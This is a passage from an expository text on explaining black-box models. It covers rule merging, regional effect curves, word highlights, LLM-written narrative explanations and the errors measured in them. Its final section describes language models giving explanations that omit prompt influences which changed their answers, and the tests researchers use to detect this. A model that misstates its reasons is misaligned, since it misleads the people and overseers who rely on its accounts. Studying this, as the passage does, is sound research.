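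Rules from a real model often overlap and contradict one another. Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues (2021), in *GLocalX*, developed a way to merge them step by step:

1. Start with one local rule per case, each in its own set.
2. Find the two sets that cover the most similar cases. The measure is the number of cases covered by both, divided by the number covered by at least one.
3. If rules with the same decision cover the same case, join them by dropping any condition on a feature they don't share and widening the rest. For example, "aged 50 or over and an office clerk: deny" and "aged 40 or over: deny" become "aged 40 or over: deny".
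4. If rules with different decisions cover the same case, keep the one with higher fidelity and narrow the other to reduce the overlap.
5. Accept the merged set only if it does at least as well on a score that rewards fidelity and penalizes long rules.
6. Repeat until no merge is worthwhile, then discard the rules with the lowest fidelity.

Joining can produce a rule that is too broad. The two loan anchors cover lower-income applicants with high debt and a blemished history, but they have no feature in common. Joining them would drop every condition and leave the rule "refuse everyone", so the check in step 5 is essential.

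For a random forest trained on the COMPAS re-arrest data, GLocalX reduced 1,515 local rules to six, with a fidelity of 87.0%. All the local rules together had a fidelity of only 65.8%. But a small decision tree fitted directly to the forest's outputs reached 88.6% with 30 rules, so the main gain from merging was a shorter explanation. GLocalX also needs less data. When Setzu and colleagues gave it only the rules and artificial cases drawn from an estimate of the data's distribution, fidelity fell by at most about three percentage points.

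One of the six rules that the paper prints for this forest makes the odd prediction that men under 45 with at least four prior offences will not reoffend. The labels may be swapped, since the people covered by the "will reoffend" rules had almost ten prior offences on average. Another rule only adds a condition to the one about men under 45, so it covers nobody new. Readers can spot such problems among six rules, but would probably miss them among 1,515.

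### Finding regions where one effect holds

Another approach divides the applicants into regions and describes each feature's effect within each region. ICE plots, which *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013) introduced, show that a feature's effect varies but not which other feature is responsible. One early solution clustered the ICE lines by shape, then looked for a feature that explained each cluster. *REPID* (2022) found that such clusters could still mix different effects, so it instead split the cases directly on the features that cause the differences.

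Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, extended this to several features at once and to other kinds of effect curve, including ALE. Their method, GADGET, measures how much a feature's effect varies within a region A:

R(A) = Σ [ hᵢ(v) − h̄(v) ]²

Here hᵢ(v) is case i's output when the feature has value v, minus that case's average output over all values of the feature. h̄(v) is the mean of hᵢ(v) across cases in the region, and the sum runs over all cases and values. GADGET tries every available split, keeps the one that reduces the total most, and repeats the search inside each new region.

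Suppose the executive wants to know the effect of credit history. For higher-income applicants, h is −0.175 with a blemished history and +0.175 with a clean one. For the others, h is always 0. The means are −0.0875 and +0.0875, so all 16 terms differ from their mean by 0.0875 and R is 0.1225. Splitting on debt leaves R unchanged, but splitting on income reduces it to zero and gives the executive the correct effect for each income level.

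Regions are most useful when a feature has opposite effects in different parts of the data. In one simulation by Herbinger and colleagues, a feature raised the output in half of the cases and lowered it by the same amount in the other half. The average curve was nearly flat, so the feature seemed irrelevant, but splitting the cases once into two regions recovered both effects.

The choice of effect curve matters when features are strongly correlated. At a correlation of 0.9, GADGET with partial dependence first split a neural network's cases on the wrong feature in 30% of runs, because partial dependence relies on unrealistic cases. With ALE, it always chose the right feature. Shapley values caused a different problem because they divide an interaction among all the features involved, which gives complex interactions little weight. GADGET usually stopped splitting too early unless it recalculated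 the values after each split.

### How much the regional curves explain

Regional methods can also report how much of the model's behavior they leave out. In *Effector*, Gkolemis, Diou and colleagues (2024) used their software to explain a neural network that predicts hourly bike rentals. One average curve per feature reproduced 70.3% of the variance in the network's predictions. Adding regional curves raised this to 90.2%, mainly because the effect of the hour differs between working days, which have two commuting peaks, and days off, which have one leisure peak. The team compared its software with nine other packages in July 2026. Only one of the nine, a piece of research code, also drew regional curves automatically, and none reported how much variance its explanation reproduced.

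*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) proves that if the features are independent, the sum of the partial dependence curves is the best possible summary that uses one curve per feature. Any variance the sum misses comes from interactions. For the loan model, the sum reproduces 89% of the variance, and splitting on income raises this to 100%.

Gkolemis and colleagues overstate their result when they write that someone who studies their curves and splits understands 90.2% of the bike model's behaviour. The loan model's average curves do almost as well on this measure, but they give the wrong effect of income and of history for every applicant.

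More regions give a closer match but leave more to read. In experiments with boosted trees on bike rental data, *GRANITE* reduced the disagreement between individual and average curves to 30% of its original level with one split, and to 4% with three levels of splits (up to eight regions). *GRANITE* works best when effects change abruptly. If the benefit of a clean history grew gradually with income, the bank would need many income bands to describe it accurately. *SAILS* (2026) avoids bands by fitting smooth curves that show how one feature's effect varies with another. It assumes that features interact only in pairs, and checks the fit to warn when pairs aren't enough.

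The evidence for regional methods is narrower than it looks from the number of papers, because GADGET, GRANITE and Effector share authors and all three use data from the same bike-rental scheme as a main example.

### Disagreements over classification

Like regional explanations, mean absolute SHAP values are hard to classify as local or global, because they describe the whole model but come from a local method. Søgaard (2021), in *Shortcomings of Interpretability Taxonomies for Deep Neural Networks*, examined ten ways of classifying explanation methods and found problems in all of them. The surveys he compared classified four of the six methods that appeared in more than one survey inconsistently. LIME, for instance, was usually classified as local, but one survey classified it as both local and global.

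Søgaard wants to remove output format from these taxonomies because it is independent of the method. LIME's results, for example, can appear as coefficients, rules, pictures or aggregate statistics. He also defines scope more strictly. A method is global only if it fits parameters to a sample of data, which normally has to be representative. Otherwise it is local, even if someone averages its results over thousands of cases. TREPAN is global by this definition.

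LIME is a problem for the definition because it also fits parameters, although Søgaard calls it local. It could still count as local because it generates its own sample around one case and doesn't need a representative one. By that test, however, SHAP would look global even when it explains only Anna's refusal, because it needs a background dataset that represents the right comparison group. LIME is also a counterexample to Søgaard's conclusion that only global methods can be unfaithful, which rests on the claim that local methods just read off quantities from the model. LIME's line gives Anna the wrong score when the kernel is flat.

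*A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* (Speith, 2022) examines eleven papers and attributes much of the confusion to their different ways of classifying methods. Some sort methods by how they work, others by what they produce, and others by several separate properties or a mixture of these approaches. Some of the resulting conflicts are harmless. For example, one paper calls counterfactual explanations local and another calls them example-based, but they can be both. Other conflicts are harder to justify. McDermid and colleagues describe DeepLIFT as perturbation-based and Integrated Gradients as gradient-based, while Samek and Müller classify Integrated Gradients as a perturbation method and DeepLIFT as one that uses the model's structure.

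Speith suggests three remedies:

- a combined taxonomy that treats scope, output format, the kind of result and the way a method works as separate properties, and allows a method to have several values for one property
- a searchable database of methods classified in this way
- decision trees for choosing a method, similar to the one by Arya and colleagues, but with the same method allowed on several branches and different trees for different fields.

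Speith keeps output format because it affects who can use an explanation. This fits with Søgaard's point, since a bank that has chosen a method still has to choose a format. The database would probably be the most useful remedy, because classifying hundreds of methods would quickly expose categories that don't work, though someone would have to maintain it. But even a complete database would not show how far a particular explanation applies.

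### Scope as a property of the claim

LIME's narrow fit gives Anna's credit history a weight of 0.35. People could use this number to make three claims:

- A clean history would raise Anna's score by 0.35.
- It would do the same for any higher-income applicant with a blemished history.
- It would do the same for any applicant with a blemished history.

The first two claims are true and the third is false. The method and its output are the same each time, and only the set of applicants changes. Scope is therefore best understood as a property of the claim someone draws from an explanation.

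The method still determines which claims the evidence supports. LIME's four queries near Anna support only the claim about her. The claim about higher-income applicants is true, but someone would have to check it, because LIME never queried an applicant with the higher income, low debt and a clean history. Output format matters too, because readers can see the limits of a claim in an anchor's conditions but not in a list of weights.

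Søgaard's demand for a representative sample makes more sense as a requirement for broad claims than as a way to sort methods. Suppose the bank averaged only the explanations for refused applicants. The mean absolute value for history would be 0.061 instead of 0.0875, because three of the four higher-income profiles are approvals and would be missing. The bank would have only Anna's explanation to support any claim about higher-income applicants.

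## Highlighting the words that mattered

Explanations for a model that reads text usually show the text with the words that influenced the output highlighted in colour. *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 50 papers on explaining language-processing models, and 33 of them used highlights or something similar.

### From word scores to a highlight

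Anyone who can query the model can make a highlight:

1. Submit the full text and record the score for the label that the model chose.
2. Remove or mask one word, or a random group of words as LIME does, and query the model again.
3. Use the changes in the score to give each word an importance.
4. Mark the words above some threshold, or the best unbroken span.

Suppose a model that classifies restaurant reviews gives "The food was not good" a negative score of 0.90. The table shows its scores for some altered versions of the sentence.

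| Text | Negative score | Fall from 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| The food was good | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| The food was not | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| The food was | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| not good | 0.88 | 0.02 |

Removing one word at a time gives "not" an importance of 0.80 and "good" an importance of 0.30. We can assume the other three words score close to zero.

*Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) describes two ways to use such scores to highlight k words. One takes the k highest-scoring words wherever they are, and the other takes the span of k neighbouring words with the highest total. For this sentence and k = 2, both highlight "not good". But if the review said "not at all good" and the scores for "not" and "good" stayed the same, the two-word span with the highest total would be "not at".

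Whether a method highlights separate words or an unbroken span can matter as much as the scores. *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (2022) trained new classifiers on only the highlighted parts of film reviews. With scores from Integrated Gradients, the classifier's F1 score was 59.7 out of 100 for separate words and 82.5 for unbroken spans. With scores based on attention, it was 87.9 for separate words and 83.2 for unbroken spans. The result of comparing two scoring methods can therefore depend on the selection rule.

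A yes/no highlight also discards information. At a threshold of 0.5, only "not" is marked, while at 0.2 both words are marked and look equally important, although one score is more than twice the other. Words that counted against the output either go unmarked or look the same as words that counted for it. The right length for a highlight also varies. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, highlights covered 31% of a film review but only 10% of an article about a medical trial.

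### Models that select their evidence first

Some models produce a highlight as part of making a prediction. One component selects snippets of the text, and another predicts the label from those snippets alone. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) compared such models with post-hoc highlights on seven datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each label.

DeYoung and colleagues treat these highlights as faithful by construction, because the predicting component receives no other text. They add that this assumes the two components are independent. If the components train together, the selector could classify a review as negative from the full text and pass on "not" merely to signal that label. Even with independent components, the highlight doesn't explain why the selector chose those words.

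Selecting words first can also reduce accuracy. On film reviews, the best model of this kind reached an F1 score of 0.920, compared with 0.970 for a model that read the full text. On a fact-checking dataset, however, it scored slightly higher (0.877 against 0.870). This approach requires building a new model, so it can't explain a black box that is already in use. A black box reads the whole text, so someone has to test whether the highlighted words drove its output.

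### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

ERASER tests this with two measures. Let f(x) be the model's score for its chosen label on the full text x, and let r be the highlighted words. Then

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone)

High comprehensiveness means that the score falls a lot without the highlighted words. For sufficiency, a low value is better, because it means that the highlighted words are enough to produce nearly the same score. (A highlight of the entire text has a perfect sufficiency of 0, so comparisons make sense only between highlights of similar length.)

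If we highlight "not good", comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.88 = 0.02, which is excellent. Highlighting only "not" marks less of the evidence but doubles comprehensiveness to 0.80, because removing "not" reverses the meaning of the sentence, whereas removing both words leaves no opinion. A search for the highlight with the highest comprehensiveness would therefore leave out "good".

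The single-word scores don't show this interaction. They add up to 1.10, but removing both words lowers the score by only 0.40. "The food was" has a negative score of 0.50. Adding only "not" raises it by 0.10, and adding only "good" lowers it by 0.40. If these effects simply added up, the score with both words would be 0.20. It is actually 0.90, so the interaction contributes the other 0.70. Adding "good" raises the negative score by 0.30 if "not" is present and lowers it by 0.40 if it isn't. If the other three words are always kept, the Shapley value of "good" is the average of these two effects, −0.05, which makes the word look almost irrelevant.

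Some methods therefore score combinations of words. Sun extends both measures to pairs of words and pairs of longer spans by masking or keeping each pair together. *SPEX* (2025) assumes that only a few combinations matter, which lets it find them from queries alone in inputs with about 1,000 features. It reproduced language models' outputs up to 20% more faithfully than single-feature scores did, but it needs tens of thousands of queries. Butler and Agarwal (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, need a tenth as many. They found that when a combination matters, smaller parts of it usually matter too, as "not" and "good" do here. They therefore fit boosted trees to the outputs and look for combinations in the trees.

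ERASER also tests word rankings without fixing one highlight length, by removing the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and averaging the results. On film reviews, LIME had an average comprehensiveness of 0.187, compared with 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for random scores. But attention agreed better with the words that people had marked, so LIME did better on faithfulness and attention did better on plausibility. On some of the other datasets, LIME did better on both.

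### Inputs that the model never met in training

"The food was" is a sentence fragment, and the model's training data may have contained nothing like it. Its score of 0.50 looks neutral, but after another training run it might be 0.30 or 0.70. The comprehensiveness of "not good" would then be 0.60 or 0.20, even if the two models gave every normal review the same score.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, accept that such a score accurately describes the trained model. They object that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, whereas on unfamiliar inputs the model's output depends heavily on things like the random numbers at the start of training.

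To find out which ways of removing words do the least damage, Hase and colleagues removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words in test sentences at random and measured how far accuracy fell. They used the same words for all five techniques:

- hiding the words from the model's attention mechanism
- replacing them with a special mask token
- deleting them
- setting their internal vectors to zero
- averaging the outputs over replacement words suggested by a language model.

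The first two techniques worked best. In one comparison, zero vectors reduced accuracy by about ten percentage points more than the mask token did. Suggested replacements were often more than ten points worse than the best technique, which is surprising because they should read naturally. This may be because a natural replacement can change the meaning, for example from "not good" to "very good". Someone who can only submit text can't hide words from the attention mechanism, so they may have to delete them instead.

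A model's owner can also retrain it to handle inputs with missing words. Hase and colleagues trained models on ordinary examples together with copies that had most of their words removed. This raised accuracy on damaged inputs by up to 22.9 points and lowered it on normal text by only 0.7 points on average. On a dataset of yes/no questions, the best score that a random search could find for comprehensiveness, a measure of faithfulness, fell from 55.8 to 31.6 points. Much of the original score may therefore have come from the model's reaction to strange inputs. But the retrained model is a different model, so its highlights don't explain the old one's decisions.

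The same experiments compared LIME with a random search, which tried random highlights and kept the one with the best sufficiency. With equal computing budgets, the random search scored better in nine of ten comparisons, partly because it optimized sufficiency directly and LIME did not. Still, the result suggests that LIME's top words are often not the smallest set the model needs.

### When the output is a long text

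With no label to score, one solution for a chatbot is to keep the original reply fixed and measure how probable the model finds it after each change to the prompt. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, use this to explain any statement that a user picks from a reply. If C is the set of documents in the prompt, Q the question and R the statement, they replace comprehensiveness with

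log p(R | C, Q) − log p(R | C without the top k sentences, Q)

and leave the earlier part of the reply in place. ContextCite removes random sets of sentences and fits a weighted sum in which most weights are zero. This works with few queries because a statement usually depends on only a handful of sentences. In one example, 32 altered prompts were enough for 98 sentences. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, which relies on the text of the answers, uses up to 1,000 altered prompts for 15 to 24 sentences.

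ContextCite looks for the sentences that caused a model to make a statement, whether or not they support it. If the model misreads a sentence and writes something false, ContextCite should highlight the misread sentence, while a tool that looks only for supporting evidence might find nothing.

In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) handle models that return only text by measuring how similar each new reply is to the original. To save queries, their method scores whole sentences first, then breaks only the most important ones into phrases or words. Its LIME-like version found more influential text than the SHAP library's default method in all five combinations of model and dataset, though sometimes by a small margin.

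Monteiro Paes and colleagues also showed highlights to 88 machine-learning practitioners. The participants thought highlights made with a text-similarity score explained the model better than highlights made with the model's own probabilities, although the automated tests had favoured the probabilities. The participants' answers are evidence of plausibility, not faithfulness.

Long replies cause a further problem because the text a model has already written becomes part of its input. Suppose a user writes that soup costs €6 and stew costs twice as much, then asks for the price of two stews. The model writes "One stew costs €12" and then "Two stews cost €24". The second sentence may depend almost entirely on the first one and on the question. A method that measures only the prompt's direct influence on that second sentence would then assign little or no importance to the two facts about prices.

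Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, solve this by passing the credit back through earlier sentences. If the final sentence gets 0.8 of its influence from "One stew costs €12" and 0.2 from the question, and the €12 sentence depends equally on the two price facts, each fact gets 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. In matrix form, if A holds all the direct influences, the total influences are

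A(I − A)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. On tasks that needed several steps of reasoning, this improved scores for faithfulness and for finding the known evidence by up to 40% on average. The method sets negative influences to zero, however, so it would miss a sentence that made the answer less likely. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) describes two related methods. FlashTrace follows influence back through a limited number of steps, and VTRACE combines many paths in one computation.

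Deleting a word is also awkward in generation because it shifts the position of everything after it. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) therefore hides words from the attention mechanism, while *Noiser* (2025) adds limited noise to the input. A third approach keeps each word with a probability equal to its importance score, then measures the change in the model's predictions.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that this last approach unfairly favors methods that give high scores to many words, because more of the text survives. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and Integrated Gradients kept 18, so the random scores appeared to be better at finding sufficient evidence. To correct for this, they rescaled the scores so that every method kept the same expected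 share of words. Methods then generally beat random scores only when more than half of the words remained. The models may need a lot of context, or the methods may rank the most important words badly, but the experiments don't show which explanation is right.

One of their examples resembles the restaurant review. A film review contained the phrase "very little positive", and several methods tended to mark "positive" but miss "very little", which reverses its meaning. Huang and Chan's own method marked the whole phrase, but it needs access to the model's internals.

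Most of these results come from fairly small models. Walker and Ewetz used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) tested seven prompts on eight models with at most 1.7 billion. The results may not hold for the largest commercial models.

### How readers misjudge highlights

Even a faithful highlight can mislead if people misread the colours. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short reviews in which each word had a random shade of red. Participants rated how important one word in each review had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The shade showed how important the word was, so nothing else should have affected the ratings.

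The shade had by far the largest effect on participants' ratings. Participants also rated longer words as more important, up to about eight letters, probably because the coloured area was larger. Words also got higher ratings if they were in short sentences, expressed strong sentiment, or appeared later in the experiment. Some participants relied on their own judgment instead of the highlighting. One gave a full stop a 3 despite its red colour, because they couldn't see why it would matter. In the restaurant review, "good" is longer than "not" and expresses more sentiment, so readers might overrate it relative to "not", which mattered more.

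Schuff and colleagues repeated the study with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, then with 60 people and real scores from Integrated Gradients. Word length distorted the ratings in all three studies. Sentence length and presentation order each distorted them in two, and a word's position in its sentence did so only in the German study.

The third study also tested two corrections. One used the earlier ratings to predict which words people would overrate or underrate, and made their colours lighter or darker to compensate. This removed the effect of presentation order, but word length still distorted the ratings, in a different way. The other replaced the colours with bars of equal width, one above each word, which eliminated the effect of word length. Neither correction removed most of the other distortions, so a designer would have to decide which ones matter most. The type of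 text may also matter. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (2025), the perceived helpfulness of highlighted words in medical documents depended on the kind of article and how the words were marked, and peaked at about 3 out of 5.

Neighbouring words also affect how people read a highlight. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) asked 100 crowdworkers to rate the importance of words in Wikipedia sentences. When the colours were random, a strongly coloured word could make the next word in the same phrase seem more important, as "New" might for "York", while a strongly coloured but unrelated neighbour could make a word seem less important. When the colours showed real SHAP values, the word on the right influenced the one before it within a phrase instead, so a single colour correction probably wouldn't work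 for every method.

Jacovi and colleagues question whether highlights should mark individual words. Marking phrases would show "not good" as one unit, with a single colour for its combined effect. But the reader would still have to work out that "not" had reversed the meaning of "good".

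## Explanations written in natural language

A written explanation can state something that highlighted words leave the reader to infer, such as that "not" reversed the meaning of "good". It can also make claims that aren't based on any computed result, and how often this happens depends on how the explanation is produced. A program can insert computed results into a fixed template, or a language model can rewrite them as prose. If a language model gave the original answer, people can also ask it to explain that answer.

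Danilevsky and colleagues distinguish deriving an explanation from presenting it. Templates and rewriting only present an existing explanation, such as a set of Shapley values, so anyone who has the values can check the text against them. A language model's account of its own answer comes without such values.

### Templates filled with computed results

The bank could send refused applicants a letter with gaps in it. One sentence gives the score and the cut-off, and another has the form "Compared with our average applicant, your [feature] [raised or lowered] your score by [amount]." With Anna's Shapley values, the program would produce:

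> Your score was 0.35, and we approve loans at 0.50 or more. Compared with our average applicant, your income raised your score by 0.169, your credit history lowered it by 0.131, and your debt lowered it by 0.100.

The program chooses only the names, directions and amounts, so it cannot add a reason of its own. The letter can still be false if the numbers don't match the wording. If the bank switched its background from all applicants to the profile just above the cut-off, the new values would be correct for that comparison, but the letter would still describe a comparison with the average applicant.

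The wording can also imply more than the numbers support. If the template read "Improving your [feature] would raise your score by [amount]", the bank would tell Anna that a clean history would raise her score by 0.131, when the real gain is 0.35. To tell her what a change would do, the bank has to query the model with the changed file and use a different sentence, such as "With low debt and everything else unchanged, your score would have been 0.55."

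A wording mistake in a template recurs in letter after letter, but the bank can fix it in all of them with one correction. The bank can also check the template before using it. The loan model has only eight possible applicants, so a member of staff could read every letter the template can produce.

Explanations that only restate scores in prose can be criticised for reading like a spreadsheet. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) calls these descriptions and distinguishes them from narratives, which connect the features and the decision in a story of cause and effect. Language models are good at writing narratives, but the story is also the source of most of the problems.

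### Language models that rewrite the numbers

To get a narrative, a program sends a language model a prompt that contains the computed explanation. In the experiments of Van den Bulck and colleagues, the prompt had five parts:

- a description of the data and of what the black box predicts
- an explanation of what SHAP values mean
- the applicant's profile, with typical values for accepted applicants, the predicted probability and the decision threshold
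- the three features with the largest SHAP values, ignoring signs
- the writing task, with rules about content and style.

The profile is included because a language model can't write a coherent story from SHAP values alone. But the profile also gives the language model plenty of material to invent reasons that the black box never used.

A language model might write this to Anna:

> We refused your application because your score of 0.35 was below the 0.50 we require. Your blemished credit history counted against you most, followed by your high debt, which is a particular concern at your level of income. Your income counted in your favour, but not enough to outweigh the other two.

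This is easier to read than the template's letter, and nearly all of it is right, but the clause about debt being a particular concern at Anna's level of income is wrong. In the loan model, low debt adds 0.20 at every income, and only the effect of credit history depends on income. The clause sounds plausible because many lenders do look at debt relative to income. Anna's Shapley values couldn't have supported it, because they give one number per feature and no information about how two features combine.

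The bank can tell the language model to stick to the numbers, but an instruction in the prompt doesn't guarantee anything about the output.

### Counting wrong signs, ranks and values

Researchers usually measure these errors in two steps. A second language model reads the narrative without seeing the correct numbers, and notes each feature's apparent rank, direction and value. A simple program then compares these notes with the SHAP table. For each kind of item,

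accuracy = number stated correctly / number stated

Researchers differ in how they treat missing items. He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, count a value that the narrative leaves out as correct, while Van den Bulck and colleagues exclude it. If a narrative about three features states two values and gets one right, its value accuracy is 67% by the first method and 50% by the second.

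Anna's narrative shows what these measures can miss. All three directions are right, so its sign accuracy is 100%. Its rank accuracy is zero because the letter's order is history, debt, income, while the order of her Shapley values by size is income, history, debt. But a refusal letter probably should begin with what counted against the applicant. The invented clause about debt and income doesn't lower the letter's score on any of the three measures.

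Van den Bulck and colleagues applied these measures to five language models. They trained black-box models on data about loans, employees, school students and law students, and picked 100 people with an unfavourable decision from each dataset. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Language model | Values | Signs | Ranks | Signs, loan data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9 | 98.6 | 92.4 | 98.0 |
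| GPT-4.1 | 99.8 | 94.4 | 90.6 | 92.7 |
| Mistral Large | 95.0 | 89.7 | 80.5 | 81.0 |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9 | 76.2 | 72.8 | 67.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5 | 71.2 | 72.5 | 60.5 |

Each text covers three features, so GPT-4o mini got nearly one sign wrong per text, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got about one wrong in every 24 texts. The extraction step also makes mistakes. When the team checked 100 narratives by hand, the notes were fully correct for 94. Stronger language models have come out since and may well do better. But a lender that writes thousands of letters has a reason to use a small, cheap model, and the small models in this experiment did badly.

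### Plausible falsehoods

In 86% of the sign errors, the language model presented a feature that had helped the applicant as a reason for the refusal. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements plausible falsehoods. Three values in the loan data sound bad but counted in applicants' favour: no checking account, no known savings, and a credit history labelled "critical". GPT-4o mini never described any of them correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 did so in 80% to 94% of cases.

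He and Martens found the same tendency. In their student data, a lack of family support raised one student's predicted chance of passing, but the language model wrote that it lowered the chance. This is a problem because surprising results are a large part of why people want explanations. If the black box has learned something odd, such as the link between nail fungus and a low risk of diabetes in an earlier example, a language model rewriting the explanation may replace it with something more intuitive without indicating the change.

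Sometimes the numbers in the prompt contain no reason for the black box's decision. In the study by Van den Bulck and colleagues, all three features pointed towards passing for a third of the students, although the black box had predicted failure. Two of the language models generated explanations that presented strengths as weaknesses, citing past challenges in the records of students who had never failed a class. GPT-4o mini also changed facts. Its explanations for employees who had outside job offers included the false claim that they had received few, and the suggestion that this might reflect a lack of confidence.

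Invented causes are harder to count than wrong signs because they can take any form, but one can count mentions of features that the black box never received. The prompts for the student data included each student's health and stated that the black box had not used it. GPT-4o mini still mentioned health in 28% of its texts for students whose health was fair or worse, compared with 2% for the rest. Nearly half of its mentions claimed that health had affected the outcome.

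These errors can add up to unequal treatment. In the employee data, one to five years of work experience counted in people's favour in every case, but GPT-4o mini reversed the direction in 37 of 39 texts. More women than men had that much experience, so GPT-4o mini gave the right direction for the most important feature for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men. Hiding people's sex from the language model wouldn't solve this, since the error comes from the experience value. Young employees had the same problem, and relabelling them as older made almost no difference.

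An accurate explanation can also leave some people with less information. Claude Sonnet 4.6's explanations for 38% of non-white law school applicants, but only 12% of white ones, included the accurate statement that race and gender had played no part in the decision. The explanations were limited to 250 words, and those with this statement covered fewer of the applicant's other features. Explanations for non-white applicants mentioned 15% of those features when the prompt included race and 28% when it didn't.

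### Checking the text after the model has written it

He and Martens tried to correct the errors automatically. They started with 100 narratives by a DeepSeek model from 2025, each covering four features, and deliberately used the worst of four runs. Their checker flagged 31 of the 100 as containing at least one error, although 95.8% of the signs, 90.0% of the ranks and 99.0% of the values were right. Each narrative contains a dozen of these items, so even if only a few per cent of items are wrong, a large share of the narratives can contain an error.

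A language model then revised the narratives using the checker's error reports. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in both roles, two revisions cut the number of flagged narratives from 30 to 3. (The starting figure is one lower because the same text doesn't always get the same reading.) The reports named only the feature and the type of error, so the model had to look up the correct answer in the SHAP table. More explicit instructions reduced the remaining cases for DeepSeek's newer model from 14 to 5.

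Polishing a text for plausibility can make it less faithful, even when another part of the system is checking the facts. With an added reviewer whose only job was to make the text flow, 28 of the narratives still had errors after two revisions, and rank accuracy fell from 90.5% to 86.0%. This reviewer grouped similar features together, which changed their order, and sometimes recommended reversing a feature's effect so that the story made more sense.

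Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, describe a failure in more detail. An applicant with an income of $92,000 had asked for a venture loan of the same amount, and the black box predicted a 94% chance of default. The size of the loan was by far the largest factor, but the narrative omitted it and attributed the prediction to the applicant's age, income, home ownership and venture plans. Of these, only home ownership (the applicant rented) had raised the predicted risk, and the other three had lowered it. The prompt had stated the direction of every factor it listed. This is a single case with a small language model (2.7 billion parameters), so it gives no error rate, but it shows that a carefully restricted prompt does not guarantee an accurate narrative.

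Pratama and Tseng recommend three automatic checks before a letter goes out:

- every feature in the text was in the list given to the language model
- every stated direction matches the sign of the number
- the text mentions the most important feature.

If a text fails the checks, the lender sends a template letter instead. This seems sensible, since the checks take almost no effort and the template is already safe. The checks would have stopped the letter about the venture loan but not Anna's, which names only supplied features, gets the directions right and mentions her income.

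Catching the error in Anna's letter requires checking the claims that connect the features. *A Two-Stage LLM Framework for Accessible and Verified XAI Explanations* (2026) uses a second language model as a verifier, and includes unsupported causal claims among the errors that arise in normal use. To test the verifier on rarer errors, it deliberately introduces them into correct explanations, for example by swapping the top feature or reversing a relationship. A good verifier could flag Anna's clause as unsupported, but it would have to query the loan model at different incomes to tell that the clause is false.

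None of these checks corrects the underlying numbers. Pratama and Tseng averaged LIME and SHAP scores before passing them on, although the two methods agreed poorly on how to rank the features. The direction of income's effect also varied between applicants, with the more common sign applying to only 53% of them. A narrative could reproduce such numbers perfectly and still describe the black box poorly.

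### Whether a narrative should add anything

Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) argue in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* that explanations should go beyond computed numbers. Their example is a system that recommends changing a patient's medication. A nurse who reads that kidney function contributed +0.15 still doesn't know why the new dose makes clinical sense. Drawing partly on interviews with six nursing staff and six AI experts, they propose systems that use professional knowledge and, where appropriate, prioritize plausibility in context over algorithmic detail.

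Medical reasons for a dose can be useful to a nurse whether or not the system used them, because the nurse can check them against what is known about the drug. But Anna wants to know why the bank refused her, and a general reason why lenders dislike debt could lead her to try the wrong remedy. Narrative explanations usually blend the two kinds of statement, which is much of their appeal. A letter could serve both purposes by keeping them separate, with "Your debt lowered your score" in one place and "Lenders often worry about debt because it leaves less money for repayments" in another, so that the reader can see which sentence is about the model.

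### A language model's account of its own answer

The bank's loan model can't produce text, so its explanation has to come from another source. If a language model screens the applications instead, it can generate its own explanation, either before or after its answer.

If someone asks a language model for its reasons afterwards, the model takes the application, its answer and the request as input and produces a likely continuation of that text. The continuation need not describe the calculation that led to the answer. A model that refused an applicant for some obscure reason could still write that the applicant had too much debt, because people usually explain refusals that way.

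Reasoning that a language model writes before its answer, often called a chain of thought, is a more plausible account of how the model reached that answer than an explanation written afterwards. The reasoning becomes part of the input for the answer, so it can affect the answer. For the same reason, it isn't strictly a post-hoc explanation. But the reasoning doesn't necessarily affect the answer. The model may already favour an answer and write an argument that leads there, or it may use something in the prompt without mentioning it.

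Researchers have no set of correct answers to check either kind of text against, so they have to create situations in which they know part of the answer.

### Inserting an influence

One way is to add something to the prompt that ought not to matter:

1. Ask the question and record the answer.
2. Ask again with the influence added, such as a note that the branch manager expects a refusal.
3. Keep the cases where the answer changes to the one that the influence favours.
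4. Count how many of the explanations mention the influence.

A language model may approve an applicant, then refuse the same applicant when an influence is added to the input. If its explanation cites only the applicant's debt, it omits something that changed the decision. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) requires reasoning written before an answer to give the influence as a reason. Because some answers change by chance between runs, a careful test also measures how often they change without the influence.

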